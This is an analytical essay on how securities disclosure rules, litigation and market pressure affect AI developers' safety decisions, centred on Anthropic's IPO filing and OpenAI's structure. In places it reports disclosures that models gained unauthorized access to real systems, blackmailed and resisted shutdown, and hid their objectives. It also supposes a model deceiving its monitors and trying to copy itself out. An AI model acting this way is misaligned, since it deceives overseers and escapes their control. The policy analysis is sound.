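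The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 because he had filed his claims too late. The verdict removed an obvious obstacle to a listing, but it didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises or whether the charity had received enough. Unless a higher court revives the case, those questions are now mainly for the attorneys general, who had the power to block the recapitalization in 2025 but chose to bargain instead.

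### What only a public filing can settle

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told WIRED in May that the company would keep its structure after an IPO. He argued that a PBC overseen by a nonprofit can consider its effects on society without putting shareholder value above everything else. This is only a stated intention, and OpenAI could still change the details before it lists. Anthropic's founders, for example, got their special share only in the last months before its listing.

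Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contract will survive a listing. A public Form S-1 should show whether the Class N powers will, since it has to describe the share classes and include the charter and bylaws. It should also disclose the size of the Foundation's stake, the terms of the warrant, and whether people who buy shares can vote on removing directors. The contract behind the committee's approval right may be filed as an exhibit, as Anthropic's trust agreement was. The filing is less likely to define what counts as a safety issue, and California decides when to disclose what it is investigating.

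The first change to look for is a new share class for Altman, like the one Anthropic created for its founders. If the shares carried a vote on electing directors, the Foundation would have to approve them in writing. If they cut into the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, California would also have to receive 21 days' notice. Nine of the eleven people voting on the Foundation's approval would be Altman and his colleagues on the company's board, unless some of them recused themselves.

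## What securities law makes the companies say about safety

A public filing from OpenAI should settle some of these questions because federal law sets out what a Form S-1 must contain. Most of the rules come from two acts that Congress passed after the crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new shares, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers later trading and the reports that go with it. Both exist to protect investors, so a listed AI developer may have to disclose a dangerous model if the danger could noticeably change the value of its shares, but otherwise it often does not have to.

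### The duties, from the prospectus onwards

A prospectus has to include risk factors, the main things that could make the shares a bad investment. SEC staff read the draft and send questions, but they don't vouch for the answers. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the usual notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents.

Under section 11 of the 1933 act, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration document misstated a material fact or left out one that it had to include, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company has almost no defence. Damages are roughly the offer price minus the later, lower price, so buyers have nothing to claim while the shares trade above the offer price. If a false statement about safety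 came to light and Anthropic's shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $60, buyers of the 980 million or so shares in the base offering could claim up to about $22.5 billion.

After the listing, the company files an annual report on Form 10-K and a shorter Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. In these reports, it updates its risk factors and explains any known trend or uncertainty that is likely to affect its results. The chief executive and the chief financial officer personally certify each report. A newly listed company has 90 days from the end of the period to file an annual report and 45 days to file a quarterly one, so Anthropic's annual report for 2026 is due by the end of March 2027.

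A company must report certain events on Form 8-K within four business days. These include signing or losing a major contract, changing the charter, and suffering a serious cyberattack on its own systems. The list doesn't include a dangerous test result or a model that escapes control.

The list also covers directors who resign because of a disagreement over the company's policies. The company has to describe the disagreement and file any letter the director sends about it. At Anthropic, a director chosen by the Trust could therefore make a dispute over safety public within days by resigning. A researcher's resignation for the same reason doesn't trigger any filing.

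Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") bars a company from giving material news to favoured investors or analysts before everyone else. Anthropic can still show test results to a government agency, to outside evaluators who have promised confidentiality, or to the trustees, who have no stake to trade. Amazon and Google are shareholders as well as suppliers, so Anthropic would want a written promise of confidentiality from them before sharing results.

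Rule 10b-5 bans misleading statements in connection with buying or selling any security. The ban covers blog posts and podcasts as well as filings, and already applies to OpenAI's private share sales. Investors who sue must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates SEC Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes another statement misleading. Nasdaq's rules require listed companies to announce material news promptly, but investors generally can't sue over violations of those rules.

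### What counts as material

The Supreme Court treats a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important because it significantly changes the "total mix" of available information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court told judges to assess an event that may never happen by weighing how likely it is against how much it would matter to the company.

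Courts don't literally multiply the two, but doing so shows how the test treats public danger. Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion faces two risks:

| | Delay to a flagship model | Disaster that destroys the company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 30% | 0.1% |
| Loss to shareholders if it happens | $175 billion | $1.75 trillion |
| Expected loss to shareholders | $52.5 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Damage to the public if it happens | None | $10 trillion |
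| Expected damage to the public | None | $10 billion |

Investors would want to hear about the delay. They might reasonably ignore the risk of the disaster, because their expected loss is 0.1% of their investment and most of the damage would fall on other people.

Danger to the public can still affect the share price in other ways. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. Even a rival's accident could affect the price. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

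AI safety reporting laws base their requirements on harm. California's main one, SB 53, took effect in 2026. Anthropic endorsed it after opposing an earlier, much stricter bill (Lansing 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, regardless of the effect on the developer's share price. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

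The maximum penalty under SB 53 for a false statement about safety is $1 million per violation. If the same statement were in a prospectus and the shares fell, investors could claim thousands of times as much. A developer's lawyers therefore have more reason to worry about misleading shareholders than about misleading the public.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted more space to its risk factors than most companies do. Ortutay counted 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 at SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. The length alone doesn't show candour, because warnings also protect the company. An investor who bought shares after reading that the models might misbehave can't easily claim to have been deceived if they do.

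Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the full sentence, in which Anthropic doesn't give a probability or say whether it shares the concerns. Anthropic was more direct about chemical and biological weapons, saying that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to build them.

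Several warnings concern misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that a misaligned model could undermine that research or plant weaknesses in the training of its successors. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". The company added that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the worst accidents.

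The most useful passages describe past events. Mills notes that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. It also disclosed that its models had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down.

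Anthropic told investors that its success depends on having the best frontier models, and that these models' capabilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures. Mowshowitz says its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. But Ortutay quotes Anthropic warning that the same process could take AI "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". So the plan Anthropic says it needs for commercial success could also defeat its safety work.

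Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would otherwise slow development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic has since delayed a training run on its own, so the filing was at best an incomplete guide to what it would do.

Investors have had some warning that safety may cost them money. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus mentions the directors' balancing duty, and Mowshowitz's commentary has a section called "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". If Anthropic later delays a model for safety reasons and its shares fall, such warnings would make it hard for shareholders to argue that the company had promised to put their returns first.

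Anthropic also warned that its views on safety could provoke a political backlash. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for staff. The company said it had backed political groups and expected to continue. It also disclosed several open disputes, including the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission.

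### Was the filing candid?

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning", while Mowshowitz thinks it plays the danger down quite a lot. They seem to be judging it by different standards. Mills compares Anthropic with other companies going public, none of which has warned investors about human extinction. Mowshowitz compares the filing with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere, and objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

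By Mowshowitz's standard, there is a real gap between what investors are told and what senior people at Anthropic believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that happening within the decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who read only that "concerns have been raised" would be unlikely to guess that his estimate was that high.

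State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), which reported Hubinger's remarks, predicted that the lawyers would describe extinction as regulatory, legal and reputational risk. This was about half right, since Anthropic kept the words "existential risks to humanity" but surrounded them with warnings about its brand and business.

The milder wording probably didn't break the law. The executives had stated their estimates in public, so these were already part of the total mix of information. The materiality test also works poorly for extinction. A 10% chance of losing the whole company is clearly material, but extinction would leave no investors to sue for the loss. Anthropic could still easily have mentioned the estimates, and its choice not to dwell on them supports Mowshowitz's reading.

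In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, argues that harms to other people appear in the filing only as possible costs to Anthropic. Anthropic lists even its openness as a risk, warning that its statements about AI "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti compared the filing with his own register of 103 AI risks and found that it mentions people's overreliance on AI once and doesn't mention the loss of their skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" explaining who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

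Chakravorti is right about what the prospectus leaves out, but a prospectus is for investors, and a longer one wouldn't change that. His better point is about the statement Anthropic already owes as a public benefit corporation, because the company could add what he asks for to its Public Benefit Report without any change in the law. Some of his examples are less convincing. A fraud algorithm wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands, and Kenyan workers labelled toxic text for OpenAI's models. Both are reasons to worry about AI in general, but Anthropic didn't cause either harm.

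### A dangerous test result a week before quarter-end

Suppose a listed developer tells investors in February 2027 to expect a new model in late April. On 24 March, a week before the quarter ends, the company's testers find that the model lies to the systems monitoring it and tries to copy itself to an outside server. The attempt fails, and nobody outside the company is harmed.

| Date | Event | What the company must do |
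|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Test result | File nothing, but stop people who know from trading if the result is material |
| 26 March | Finance chief speaks at a bank's conference | Avoid saying that April is on track, and avoid hinting at a delay to selected investors |
| 31 March | Quarter ends | Nothing |
| 8 April | Fifteen days after the test | Report to California by now, if the behaviour counts as a critical safety incident |
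| Late April | Company announces its results | Make sure that any forecast takes the delay into account |
| 17 May | Quarterly report due | Discuss the delay if it is likely to have a material effect |

The test wouldn't change the first-quarter accounts, because the model wasn't going to earn anything before April. But the quarterly report has to cover risks the company knows about when it files, even if it learned of them after the quarter ended, so the result could still belong in it.

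Whether the company has to tell investors depends mostly on what happens next. If engineers fix the problem in ten days and the model comes out on time, investors may never hear about the test. If the company cancels the model, the news is almost certainly material. A six-week delay falls in between. In the earlier example, it cost about $780 million in sales, or 4.6% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Accountants often use 5% as a first rule of thumb, but the SEC's staff warn against relying on it alone. A loss below 5% could be material if it made the company miss a revenue target in a financing contract, or if investors took the delay as a sign that the model couldn't be made safe.

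The February forecast was honest at the time, and courts disagree about whether a company must update an honest forecast that later events have made outdated. But anyone who repeats it after 24 March, knowing about the test, is making a new statement that could be fraudulent. The finance chief can decline to discuss the schedule. If the company had planned to sell more shares that month and the result was material, it would have to disclose the result first or postpone the sale.

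In a case about Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, a federal appeals court held in 2023 that a company can mislead investors if its risk factors describe a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. A developer whose models have already deceived their monitors therefore shouldn't write only that they "could" do so. Anthropic seems to have drafted with this in mind. It said its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

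The company may keep the test transcripts, the methods and the staff's estimates of the danger private, as long as leaving them out doesn't make its other statements misleading. It can also keep using the model internally. Securities law wouldn't require it to tell the public anything for at least 54 days, and perhaps not at all.

California's law fills only part of this gap. It doesn't count deception as a critical incident if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. If the model had behaved this way during ordinary work and materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, the company would have had to tell the state, which could keep the report confidential. When the company released the model, it would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, which might be misleading if it left out the episode.

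If the model had instead broken into another company's systems, the developer might not have had to file an 8-K under the rule on cyberattacks, which covers attacks that endanger a company's own systems or data. The victim might have had to file one if it was listed and the damage was material.

### What investors have sued over so far

Investors have mostly sued over promises about what AI can do and when it will arrive. The closest match to the February forecast is a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at a conference on 19 May 2026 that the Gemini 3.5 Pro model would be out the next month, and he repeated the date on an investor call on 3 June. On 16 July Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Lawsuit Says Company Misled Investors About Gemini 3.5 Pro Launch* (2026) summarizes the complaint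 of 2 October, which alleges that Alphabet hid "disappointing training results". According to Levine (2026), in *Alphabet Investors Sue Over Gemini 3.5 Pro Delay*, no court had yet allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all affected investors.

The suit is at an early stage and may fail. But a developer that announces a release date and then gets alarming safety test results, rather than disappointing ones, could face the same claim. The easiest way to avoid such a claim is to announce fewer dates. That would probably be good for safety, because staff could ask for more testing without breaking a public promise.

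A pension fund sued Microsoft in June 2026, claiming that the company hid problems with its Copilot assistant and the strain that demand for AI was putting on its cloud business (Levine, 2026, *Microsoft AI Class Action Lawsuit*). A separate suit accuses Microsoft's leaders of praising its AI products while the company broke copyright law and fell behind other developers (Law360, *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*). Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports a derivative suit over copyright and the use of people's faces and voices.

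The SEC has also brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a drive-through ordering system that needed human help with most orders. That April it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, for claiming that AI completed purchases that contractors actually made.

None of these cases depends on whether a frontier model was dangerous. Two cases from older industries give a better idea of what such a case might look like, and in both the company paid for its statements about safety only after people had died. In 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine. Investors sued over the company's claims about its safety record, including its published accident rate, and the case settled for $265 million. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges over assurances it gave about the 737 MAX after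 a fatal crash.

People who think that AI developers endanger the public have used other laws. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a California court to order the companies to change their conduct. The plaintiffs accuse the developers of knowingly building technology that could be catastrophic, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). Anthropic's admissions in its prospectus, published less than three weeks earlier, could help the plaintiffs show that it knew of the danger, and the company had foreseen that its statements could be used this way.

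California sued OpenAI four days later. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Neither Bonta nor the nonprofits have to show that a shareholder lost money, but a listed company must still disclose such suits to investors if they are material.

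### More facts but perhaps vaguer promises

Disclosure has been most useful on money and contracts. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research told Ortutay that one of the great things about American markets was how clearly companies had to state their risks. Outsiders interested in safety gained at least as much from the accounts as from the risk disclosures. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. The $780 million delay for six more weeks of tests would use about 0.6% of the $131 billion. Anthropic has large bills due within the year, but it would struggle to argue that it couldn't afford the delay.

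Outsiders had to rely on a leak to see OpenAI's 2025 accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports revenue of $13.07 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion, from audited figures that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. If OpenAI listed, it would have to publish such figures regularly. It would also have to disclose major contracts, though companies may redact confidential details that aren't material.

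The same liability may discourage companies from making precise safety promises. Courts often dismiss suits over "puffery", meaning statements so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on them. In 2019, for example, an appeals court rejected a suit against the health insurer Cigna over its statements about integrity and compliance. A developer therefore runs little legal risk by writing "safety is central to everything we do", but "we run these four tests before every release" is a factual claim, and investors can sue if the developer skipped a test and the shares fell when the news came out.

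The legal risk is smaller for promises about the future, because breaking one isn't fraud by itself. Investors would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it went on presenting the policy as current after abandoning it. A developer can therefore publish a precise rule and change it later, as long as it announces the change before acting on it. Because securities law mainly punishes companies for breaking their rules in secret, people who care about safety at least get a chance to object.

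Lawyers may still prefer the vague version because it is easy to defend, and Anthropic's commitments have become looser. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post, describes how the company replaced numerical limits in its safety framework with more qualitative ones in October 2024. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, then cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and adopted goals that it calls nonbinding. Lawyers preparing for a listing could explain these changes, but the loosening began long before Anthropic filed anything with the SEC, and competition explains it at least as well.

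OpenAI would have less room to become vague, because a prospectus would have to accurately describe the charter's rule that directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. If the directors then weighed revenue in such a decision, and the shares fell when this became public, investors could sue on the grounds that the prospectus had misled them, even if they had bought the stock only to make money.

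## How markets press on a company whose shareholders cannot outvote its board

An Anthropic shareholder who thinks the company spends too much on safety can't replace the directors, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, and would probably lose in court. The shareholder can still sell. If enough people sell, the share price falls, and critics of the listing expect a falling price to achieve what votes can't. Their argument has four steps:

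1. Safety work costs money now, while most of its benefit comes years later or goes to people who own no shares.
2. Investors therefore pay less for the stock of a company that does a lot of it.
3. A lower share price hurts the people who run the company even if nobody can vote them out, because they have to raise money, keep their staff and satisfy lenders.
4. So they spend less on safety, or release models sooner, than they would without a listing.

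Even a founder who cares only about safety has to pay for chips, so markets can press on a company without anyone being greedy. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School made roughly this case in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), predicting that the stock price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits and that investors would then press the company. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend" to business or political pressure.

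### Harm that comes later and harm to other people

The first step combines two problems, one of which is investors' impatience. Suppose a company can spend $1 billion today to avoid a 10% chance of losing $20 billion in ten years, an expected saving of $2 billion. An investor who wants a return of 7% a year would value that saving at just over $1 billion today and approve the spending. An investor who wants 12% would value it at about $640 million and object.

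The other problem is that the harm may fall on outsiders. In the earlier example, a 0.1% chance of a disaster cost shareholders $1.75 billion on average and the public $10 billion. If removing that risk required $5 billion of safety work, shareholders would be $3.25 billion worse off if the company paid for it, however patient they are.

The law professor Mark Roe stresses this distinction in *Missing the Target* (2022), which argues that people blame the stock market's short horizon for far too much. A company that plans for the next fifty years may still pollute a river if the harm falls on others. The usual cures for short-termism, such as less frequent reports and more loyal shareholders, would therefore address only some of people's worries about AI.

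Some investors do bear the outside costs. A large index fund owns shares in nearly every listed company, so such a disaster would hurt the rest of its portfolio, and it has good reason to want the $5 billion spent. But index funds rarely trade on such news, and the investors who move the price mostly care about what Anthropic itself will earn.

Anthropic's offering is slight evidence that investors will tolerate spending on other people. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the quarter's costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation matching programme. Without them, Anthropic would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Investors knew this and still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had proposed a few days earlier. But the donations didn't delay any product, and these investors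 were paying for growth, so a delayed model would be a harder test of their tolerance.

### The price of the next share sale

A lower share price makes new capital more expensive. To raise $50 billion at $83 a share, Anthropic would have to sell about 602 million new shares. After a 20% fall in the price, it would have to sell about 753 million. With roughly 18 billion existing shares, the current owners would give up 4.0% of the company instead of 3.2%.

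That is a tolerable cost for a company that seldom needs to raise money. How often Anthropic will need to depends on its bills, nearly all of them for computing:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| All purchase and lease commitments, to 2045 | about $900 billion |
| Due within twelve months of 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Due before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| Kept from the offering and the private sale | about $117 billion |
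| Cash and short-term investments after the listing | roughly $200 billion |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |

Zinner took the total, the bill for the first twelve months, and the $117 billion from the final prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the figure for 2030 from an amendment of 10 November, and Phillips's *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (2026) gives the cash estimate.

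The $117 billion alone would pay the first year's commitments and leave about $46 billion. The commitments then rise to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year. Even if it put none of that towards the commitments, its $200 billion would last until about November 2028. Anthropic therefore depends little on its share price as a source of money for the next two years, but it needs to grow because sales at the current rate won't cover the later commitments.

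Anthropic has left itself some margin. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company planned its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are sound, sales should beat the plan about nine times in ten. The company would find it hardest to afford a long safety pause, and to sell more stock, if sales fell below the plan.

Sharma advises boards to have the finance chief model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. For Anthropic, about $17 billion of commitments would come due in that time. If the delayed model would have added 10% to sales, the company would lose about $1.7 billion of revenue. Even if it sold nothing for the 90 days, it would lose about $17 billion, less than a tenth of its cash. So Anthropic can afford such a delay, and the listing made that easier. Amodei made the same point at the Nasdaq when he said the money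 strengthened the company's resolve.

### Employees who own the stock

NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each, or roughly $16 million if the total includes the founders' shares. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the staff $23 billion, more than the company's third-quarter revenue.

The share price also affects hiring and retention. Suppose Anthropic gives an engineer $2 million of stock at $83 a share, or about 24,100 shares. If the price falls by 20%, the grant is worth $1.6 million, and a competitor can offer to make up the difference. Anthropic must then grant about 6,000 more shares or risk losing the engineer. The board would face the same choice for thousands of employees even if it controlled every vote.

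Employees with this much at stake may also press for faster releases, or find reasons to believe a model is ready. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects so many new multimillionaires to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

But rich employees can afford to quit. At a private company, staff often can't sell their stock until management arranges a sale, and management can use that against them. In 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed lifelong promises not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. A former employee with listed shares in an ordinary brokerage account would have much less to fear from speaking out. Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading,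 which would cover several years' living costs for a researcher with an average holding.

It is too early to tell which effect is stronger. For *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned over safety in September, joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. The strain and the resignation came before the stock began trading on an exchange. Growth from a small group of safety researchers to more than 5,000 people would probably have changed the culture even without a listing.

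### A forecast to meet every three months

Analysts at banks and brokers publish forecasts of a listed company's sales and profit for each quarter. Investors treat the average forecast, called the consensus, as the target. A company that misses it can lose several percent of its value in an afternoon, even if its business has hardly changed. Managers who expect a miss look for spending to cut or sales to bring forward.

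Cutting safety research is an easy way to raise short-term profit. Under American accounting rules, $1 billion spent on research lowers profit by $1 billion in the period when the company spends it. If the company instead buys $1 billion of servers and uses them for five years, profit falls by $50 million a quarter. This difference matters less at Anthropic, which rents most of its computing, than at a company that builds its own data centres.

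The best-known evidence that managers act this way comes from *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2004), a survey of 401 financial executives and in-depth interviews with 20 others. About 78% said they would give up some of the company's economic value to report smoother earnings, and about 80% would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target. According to the 2005 version, most managers would avoid starting a project worth more than it cost if it meant missing analysts' consensus forecast for the quarter. Graham said in *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, that the researchers had expected accounting tricks and were surprised to find executives changing real business decisions.

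Those executives were describing projects that would have made their own shareholders richer. They would presumably find it even easier to cut spending that mainly protects strangers. But the survey dates from late 2003, had a low response rate, recorded what people said they would do, and had no comparison group of private companies. Most of the executives worked at established businesses with steady profits, and investors judged them on those profits.

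Investors judge Anthropic differently for now. It reported a net loss of roughly $23 billion for the third quarter, nearly $22 billion of it from a noncash accounting charge, and still sold more stock than any company before it. Investors would hardly notice if the safety team spent a few hundred million dollars more, but they would notice a late model because it would slow revenue growth. If quarterly targets cause harm at Anthropic, they will probably distort release dates before they affect the safety budget.

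According to Sharma, Anthropic's safety framework gives the chief executive, Amodei, and a designated safety officer the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Trust must also approve the assessment if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the same risk. In other cases, the two officers decide whether to wait, and Amodei will also have to answer analysts' questions about revenue.

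Federal regulators may soon let listed companies report less often. On 5 May, the SEC (2026) proposed letting them file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of quarterly reports. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a campaign page, claims that the proposal drew more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed, and says the SEC plans to go ahead anyway. The change was still only a proposal on 24 November, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), in which four professors argue that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

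Even if the SEC adopts the rule, Anthropic couldn't use it fully right away. *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies*, by the law firm Hunton, points out that Nasdaq separately requires companies to give shareholders quarterly figures, though Hunton expects the exchanges to consider changing their rules.

Researchers disagree about how much past changes in reporting frequency affected investment. American companies moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports at different times between 1950 and 1970. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam compared companies that switched with similar ones that didn't, and found that investment fell substantially after a switch. Britain required quarterly updates from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014, though fewer than one in ten companies had stopped issuing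 them by the end of 2015. In *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017), Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found that neither British change had a material effect on investment.

The British updates could be mostly descriptive, with few numbers, so the British change was milder than the American one. But the British evidence is more recent, and it suggests that companies keep reporting every quarter because investors expect it. Half-yearly reports would also leave outsiders with less information. In the earlier example of an alarming test result in March, the first regular report that might discuss the delay would come in August instead of May.

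### Suppliers who also lend money and own shares

Anthropic buys computing from companies that also finance it. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. It also leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo found the terms among the exhibits to the filing. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. Broadcom can make a breach expensive without a vote, because notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%, which would add $400 million in first-year interest for every $10 billion issued.

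Anthropic also owes three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity it orders, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The minimums are $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, due as each company delivers the capacity. If Anthropic stopped training a model for safety reasons, it would still have to pay for the chips it had reserved as they arrived. Google would lose little, since it would still be paid, and would have no particular reason to complain. Anthropic would therefore be under financial pressure even if nobody objected to its decision. It could reduce the loss by using the idle chips for safety research or to serve existing customers.

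The listing reduced one kind of supplier leverage. Before the listing, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion if it met certain conditions. Google bought $10 billion of stock in the private sale, which counted against that commitment. AMD, a chipmaker, also bought $2.5 billion of stock with money that would otherwise have depended on the delivery of its chips. Anthropic turned $12.5 billion of conditional money into cash that neither company can withhold. Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of the remaining rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

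### Do listed companies really look less far ahead?

In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested roughly half as much relative to their assets and responded less to better opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, as one would expect if the market were the cause. But the private companies in the data mostly had only a handful of owners each, whereas Anthropic before its listing had outside investors who had put in tens of billions of dollars and expected large returns.

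Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) is closer to the case because it follows companies that wanted to list. Weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw, so simply comparing those that listed with those that withdrew would be misleading. Bernstein instead used changes in the Nasdaq index during the two months after a company filed, since a fall makes the company more likely to withdraw for reasons that have little to do with its research. Among companies that filed between 1985 and 2003, listing reduced the quality of later inventions by about 40%, measured by how often other patents cited them. The number of patents didn't fall. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work, but the companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from others.

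If safety research is like other research with distant rewards, this is a reason to worry about who leaves Anthropic over the next few years. However, patent citations measure influence, and no one has done a similar study of safety work. Bernstein also found a smaller decline where the chief executive chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss, so voting control may protect research to some extent.

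Roe would question how much such studies show about the economy as a whole. If listed companies were badly short-sighted, American spending on research and development should have shrunk, but it has grown. Investors paid high prices for Amazon and Tesla for years while the two made little or no profit. And if listed companies pass up a good long-term project, a private company can take it on. The first two points are good reasons not to assume that investors will punish Anthropic for thinking ahead. The third is less reassuring here, because a careful company can develop a drug that a careless one neglected, but it can't prevent a disaster at the careless company.

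Judging by Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg cites, investors don't seem to penalize a company for founder control for long. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Shares in such companies have had strong returns since 1980, which means the companies could have charged more for them when they listed.

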